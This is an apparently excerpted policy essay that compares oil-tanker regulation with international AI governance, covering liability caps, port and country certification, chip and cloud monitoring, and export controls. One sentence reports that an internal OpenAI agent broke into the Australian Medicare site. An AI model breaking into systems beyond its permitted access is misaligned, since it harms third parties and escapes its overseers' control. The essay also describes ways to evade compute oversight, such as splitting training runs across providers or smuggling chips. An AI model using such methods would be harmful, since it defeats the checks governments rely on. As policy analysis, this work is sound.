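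Developers might choose the most lenient certifying body, as some shipowners choose a lenient flag. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. For example, a government could withdraw a lax body's licence and the legal protection of every developer it had certified. Even then, victims of misuse would lose their claim against the party most able to pay. Giving up that claim in exchange for certification is worthwhile only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

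An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, SB 3444, would limit lawsuits against AI developers over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that carelessly left its model weights poorly secured might therefore still qualify. Under OPA 90, by contrast, a tanker owner can lose its liability limit if a violation of a federal safety rule caused the spill, even without recklessness.

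A similar condition would suit a cap on AI liability, provided that the safety rules were specific. A court could establish whether a developer had encrypted its weights or skipped a shutdown drill. If the law only required developers to follow their own safety plans, the threat of losing the cap would encourage them to write vague ones. The threat also works only if the cap is lower than what the developer is worth. A developer worth $20 billion could lose another $15 billion by breaking a rule if the cap were $5 billion, but nothing more if it were $200 billion. Insurers should have to pay victims whether or not the developer broke a rule, or the victims of the worst conduct might receive the least.

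OPA 90 also removes the liability limit if an owner knows, or has reason to know, of a spill and fails to report it. A similar rule for AI could reduce Ramakrishnan's disclosure problem. A developer that found a break-in could keep its limit by reporting the break-in promptly, and one that avoided checking its logs might lose the limit because it had reason to know. But a developer that reported a break-in would still have to pay for the harm, up to the limit, so it would still have some incentive to keep quiet.

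## How one standard can bind many countries

A country's liability rules and design standards are of little use against a company that its courts and inspectors can't reach. This problem was extreme in shipping. Allen's *Revisiting the Thames Formula*, a law review article on the IMO, notes that the *Erika* was built in Japan and had an Italian owner, a Maltese flag, an Italian classification society and an Indian crew. The ship polluted the French coast, but its charterer was the only French party among those responsible for it.

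The tanker argument's sixth premise is that one standard can bind many countries. This is largely true of tankers, because a ship has to enter a port to deliver its oil, and the port's inspectors can check it whatever flag it flies. AI has several possible checkpoints, but each misses something important.

### Flags, certificates and ports

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the flag state has the main duty to ensure that a ship meets international rules. It must survey the ship before registering it and at intervals afterwards. Many flag states leave the surveys and certificates to classification societies.

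IMO's members can tighten the technical rules without ratifying a new treaty each time. Under a procedure called tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect unless a set share of countries, typically a third, objects. By August 2008, ships registered in countries that had joined MARPOL made up 99% of the world's shipping tonnage.

Enforcement by flag states is much weaker, because an owner can move a ship to a more lenient register. Allen quotes Lord Donaldson, who led a British inquiry into pollution from shipping, as calling flag states a "broken reed".

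Port states can do more because a ship that enters a port comes under local jurisdiction. Inspectors normally start with the ship's certificates, and they can examine the ship itself if they have clear grounds to doubt the certificates. If a ship is unseaworthy and threatens the marine environment, they must stop it from leaving, except to go to a repair yard. A port state that delays a ship unduly owes the owner compensation. MARPOL's members also apply its rules to visiting ships from non-member countries, so an owner can't avoid the rules by choosing a non-member's flag.

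A single strict port might lose business to its neighbours, so European authorities agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections. By 2006, nine regional agreements covered the world's main sea areas. Inspectors record which flags' ships perform badly, and ships flying those flags can expect more inspections and costly delays.

The United States runs its own programme. The Coast Guard chooses which ships to board partly by the records of their owners, flags and classification societies. In the first year of a stricter regime that began in 1994, it boarded more than 16,000 foreign vessels, found faults on 30% of them and detained 2%, or about 320. In 2006 it detained 110.

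### How the United States changed the worldwide rules

The Law of the Sea Convention lets a country set stricter conditions for entering its ports than the international rules, if it publishes them and doesn't discriminate against foreign ships. A country with a large market can use this power to pressure everyone else.

After the American tanker accidents of 1976 and 1977, President Carter sent the transportation secretary to London with demands for stronger rules, and was willing to act alone if IMO's members refused. The proposals included double hulls, and other governments accepted segregated ballast and crude oil washing in 1978 largely to avoid that more expensive requirement. The threat produced a compromise stricter than the 1973 treaty but well short of what the United States had wanted.

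Under OPA 90, anyone who ordered a new tanker and might want to carry oil to the United States needed a double hull. Many owners were therefore going to buy double hulls anyway, which gave their governments less reason to oppose the worldwide rule of 1992.

European governments applied similar pressure after the *Erika* and *Prestige* wrecks. At one point, EU members claimed the right to expel single-hull tankers from waters up to 200 nautical miles offshore, even those that complied with MARPOL. IMO's members then agreed to a faster phase-out. Allen thinks that decision arguably broke their long-standing policy of not applying new construction rules to existing ships without a compelling need.

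A powerful country can also block a standard. In October 2025, the IMO's members were due to adopt a rule on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. The United States threatened tariffs and port fees against countries that supported it, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. A speaker on the podcast Cleaning Up (2025) suggested that the American government fought the rule so hard because countries comply so widely with MARPOL that it would have reduced demand for oil and gas.

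### Why a standard can spread by tipping

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that network effects make a technology more attractive as more countries use it, so once enough countries have adopted it, the rest can benefit from doing so too. Barrett cites the rules on ballast tanks and double hulls as an example, but describes the mechanism more fully for a possible rule on hydrogen-powered container ships. As more governments barred ships that ran on other fuels, the rest would have more reason to do the same.

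An example with invented figures shows how one tanker standard could bind many countries. Suppose that ten countries each handle a tenth of the world's oil trade. Requiring double hulls costs each country $100 million a year in higher freight charges and saves it $30 million a year in spill damage on its own coast. A country without the rule loses $15 million a year for every other country that has it, because its shipowners can't use those countries' ports and the old ships turned away there come to its own ports instead.

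| Other countries with the rule | Yearly loss from staying out | Total yearly benefit of joining | Worth $100 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $30 million | No |
| 3 | $45 million | $75 million | No |
| 4 | $60 million | $90 million | No |
| 5 | $75 million | $105 million | Yes |
| 9 | $135 million | $165 million | Yes |

No country would adopt the rule alone. Once five have adopted it, each of the others gains by joining, and once all ten have, none gains by leaving.

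Now suppose that one country is as large as three of the others, and that it adopts the rule by itself after a disastrous spill. Each country that hasn't adopted the rule now loses $45 million a year, which isn't enough to make an ordinary country join. But a country that would also save $60 million on its own coast joins, because its total benefit is $105 million. The loss from staying out then rises to $60 million, which is enough to bring in a country that would save $45 million on its coast. After that, all the others gain by joining.

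*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that treaties that use trade to make countries cooperate on problems such as climate change create, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A standard can therefore fail even if every country would be better off with it, because each is waiting for the others.

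The history of double hulls fits this model only partly. The United States, a large market, did move first, but the rule then spread through a single treaty amendment instead of a series of national port bans. Nobody seems to have measured what other countries would have lost by refusing. American pressure may have mattered mainly because it changed the negotiations at the IMO. If so, an AI standard would need a similar forum as well as a large market.

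### Tankers with nothing to lose

Threatening to exclude a ship from ports doesn't work if the ship has already lost access to them. Western sanctions on Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil have led to the growth of a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. In the example above, the $15 million loss for each closed market doesn't apply if those markets are already closed to the ship.

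Estimates of the fleet's size in 2025 ranged from about 600 ships to well over 1,000, depending on which ones analysts counted. By the end of that year, the EU had barred almost 600 ships from its ports.

Most of these tankers probably still have double hulls. A ship that was 20 years old in 2026 was built in 2006, long after the rule for new tankers took effect, and nobody would pay to remove its second hull. Owners are more likely to neglect maintenance, insurance and proper registration, which cost money every year. This fits Mitchell's finding that compliance was better with rules about equipment than with rules about conduct.

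One of these tankers, the *Eventin*, lost power in January 2025 and drifted off the German island of Rügen with about 99,000 tonnes of Russian oil aboard. Tugs brought it under control before any oil spilled. The *Caroline Bezengi*, wrecked off Oman in 2026, also belonged to this fleet.

Coastal states can't impose their own construction or equipment rules on a tanker that is only passing by, and they can do little to stop it at sea even if it breaks international rules. But a foreign navy may board a ship without a valid flag to check its nationality, so many recent interventions have involved ships with false or missing flags.

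Estonia detained the *Kiwala* in April 2025 because it had no valid flag, and released it about two weeks later. When Estonia tried to inspect another tanker in May, a Russian fighter jet entered its airspace. France boarded the *Boracay* in September and let it go within days. The United States went further and seized the *Skipper* off Venezuela in December and the *Marinera* in the North Atlantic in January 2026, although the *Marinera* had switched to a Russian flag during the chase.

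The ports that receive the oil could inspect these ships much more easily. China and India, the main buyers of Russian crude, both belong to regional inspection agreements. But detaining many of the tankers would cut off oil they want to buy. Port state control works best when the importing country cares more about safety than about the cargo.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that borrows from shipping, aviation and the rules against money laundering. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

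Aviation already has something similar. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to international standards. If one doesn't, the agency can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

To earn a certificate, a country might have to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, a threshold of 10^24 operations for training runs, a tenth of the EU's figure. National regulators would deal with the companies, which would make it harder for rival governments to learn the companies' secrets.

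Members might also have to write the trade bans into their own laws. Governments are often reluctant to punish a country that breaks a treaty, because each would rather someone else bore the cost. If the bans were already law, trade would stop unless governments acted to keep it going. But if a few large markets left, others might follow and the system could collapse.

A certificate for a whole country resembles a flag state's assurance that its ships are safe. Countries began to inspect foreign ships in their ports more closely because they had learned not to rely on such assurances. A country could test a foreign model over the internet, but it couldn't see whether the developer had protected the weights or could shut the model down. To check those safeguards, it would have to trust the other country's regulator or send its own inspectors abroad.

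The proposed import ban also covers too much. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries banned trade with non-members in chemicals that damage the ozone layer and in products containing them. Barrett reports that they had also intended to ban products made using the chemicals, but experts judged this unworkable. A laboratory can detect the gas in a refrigerator, but no test at the border can show whether a chair's designer used an uncertified AI model. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban limited to AI services and devices with built-in models would be more realistic, and the ozone treaty succeeded without its wider ban.

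### Chips, data centres, cloud providers and markets

Governments could also check the hardware used to train and run models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI chips and rates how close each is to being usable. The table draws partly on those ratings.

| Checkpoint | What officials can check | Readiness | What they can miss |
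|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | The buyer and destination | In use | Resale through other countries, rented computing |
| Data centres | Power use and heat | Usable for rough detection | AI training that looks like other heavy computing |
| Cloud providers | Customers, chip-hours and types of work | Partly in use | Jobs split among providers, privately owned chips |
| Market access | Models offered to local customers | In use | Copied weights and internal use |

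Of these, chips are the most like ports because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But export officials see a chip only when someone sells it. Ansari notes that the controls themselves can't show who uses the chip later or whether someone has moved it to another country. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed computers with the company's chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News.

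A meter on the chip could record how many operations it performed, or stop it at a set limit. Current Nvidia chips have performance counters, but their designers intended them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. A more secure design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that a full version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. If work began now, the meters would be ready between 2032 and 2034 for use in a treaty.

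Large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

With cooling, such a site would draw well over 100 megawatts, and its heat would show up in infrared images. But heavy power use doesn't prove that a company is training an AI model, because running climate and financial models also takes a lot of power. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms.

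Cloud providers know more, since they already record chip-hours and network use for billing. Researchers have used such data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy when customers weren't trying to disguise it. That may not be accurate enough. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 large jobs are AI training, and the method is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would correctly flag 19 training jobs and wrongly flag 49 others, so most of the jobs it flagged would not be AI training.

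A customer could also divide the work. If five providers each supplied 2 × 10^25 operations, none would see the customer reach a threshold of 10^26. Regulators could catch this by combining the providers' records, but only if they all knew who the customer really was and their governments were willing to share the data. (Splitting one training run across several sites also slows it down, so the trick has a cost.)

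Ansari points out that the tools a treaty between rivals would need most are also the least developed. Records from cooperative cloud providers may be enough for a domestic regulator, but not for a government that suspects another of cheating. Meters built into chips need only make tampering detectable, not impossible. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. But chip manufacturing may spread to more countries before the meters are ready, which would make it harder to put one in every chip.

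### Models that never pass a checkpoint

A thief can send a model's weights abroad over a network or carry them on a disk, and customs officers would have little chance of finding the copy. Running the model takes much less computing power than training it, so many more groups could use it than could have built it. It might also run on too few chips to attract attention.

Published weights are even harder to control, because no government can recall the copies. Regulators would have to act before publication, and if one country allowed a model to be published, it would be available in all the others.

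Market access also gives a country no control over models that a foreign developer uses only internally. A developer that uses a powerful model to design its next one may sell nothing abroad until much later. In the meantime, the internal model could cause harm in other countries, as when an internal OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare site. Australia could have threatened to keep OpenAI's products off its market, but that would have penalised the company after the breach, with no inspection of the agent beforehand.

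Checks on chips and data centres are better suited to models that developers use internally, because training and running a large model takes hardware whether or not anyone sells access to it. These checks would mainly measure how much computing power a developer was using, and would provide little information about what the model could do or how carefully the developer was supervising it.

### Export controls on models

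The United States has already used export controls to restrict models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had asked companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but stated that it did not require a license. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

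This episode shows that a government can quickly stop a developer within its borders from offering a model, but it is weaker evidence that a country could impose a standard on others. OPA 90 specified what foreign shipowners had to build to enter American ports. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information, so a foreign government that wanted to adopt the same standard would not have known what it was.

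On 16 October 2026, China also proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. A Chinese developer could therefore need a licence to install a model in a data centre abroad, but not to serve the same customers from China.

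The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. China's economic planning agency also said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. Other countries could eventually compare their own standards with China's.

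Export controls can keep a dangerous model from leaving a country, but they don't protect that country from models that come in. A safety standard would spread by tipping only if countries also refused foreign models that failed to meet it and admitted those that complied.

### Rivalry and the incentive to join

A country has a reason to meet a standard if compliance gets it something it would otherwise lack. Advanced chips would be an obvious reward for China, but Trager and colleagues expect that certification would probably not be enough to obtain them, because current export controls also depend on other considerations, such as geopolitics. If the United States would withhold the chips whatever China did, offering them would give China no reason to comply, just as a threat to close European ports would not influence the owner of a tanker already banned from them.

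The World Internet Conference argues that export controls make countries less willing and able to cooperate on AI safety. Its report had a Chinese co-leader and many Chinese contributors, and China would benefit if the controls ended, but the argument is plausible. Controls also encourage a country to develop its own chips, and once it has them, it gains less from joining a shared standard. But if the United States gave up the controls without getting anything in return, it would have less to offer in negotiations.

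Rivalry was less of an obstacle in some other industries. The nuclear powers disagreed about much else, but all wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. On AI, a government might see inspections as a chance to learn its rival's secrets, or safety rules as a way to slow the leader down. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that a smaller group of countries could begin and admit others later. Going by the tanker example, this would work if the group's markets were large enough to reach the tipping point. If neither the United States nor China joined, the group would have little leverage over the countries that develop most frontier models.

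Harsher trade penalties wouldn't necessarily help. Barrett warns that more severe penalties are often less credible, since they can also hurt the country that imposes them. A country whose hospitals and banks depended on American AI might hesitate to ban it over a failed inspection. Governments that expect strict enforcement may also insist on a weaker standard to avoid the penalties.

According to Barrett, countries would limit themselves without any penalties if crossing a known threshold would be catastrophic for all of them. Each would then have a reason to stay below it as long as the others did. Some people in both countries see advanced AI in roughly these terms. In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But governments would also have to agree on roughly where the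 threshold was. If they were unsure, each might go a little further than its rival, hoping the danger was still some way off.
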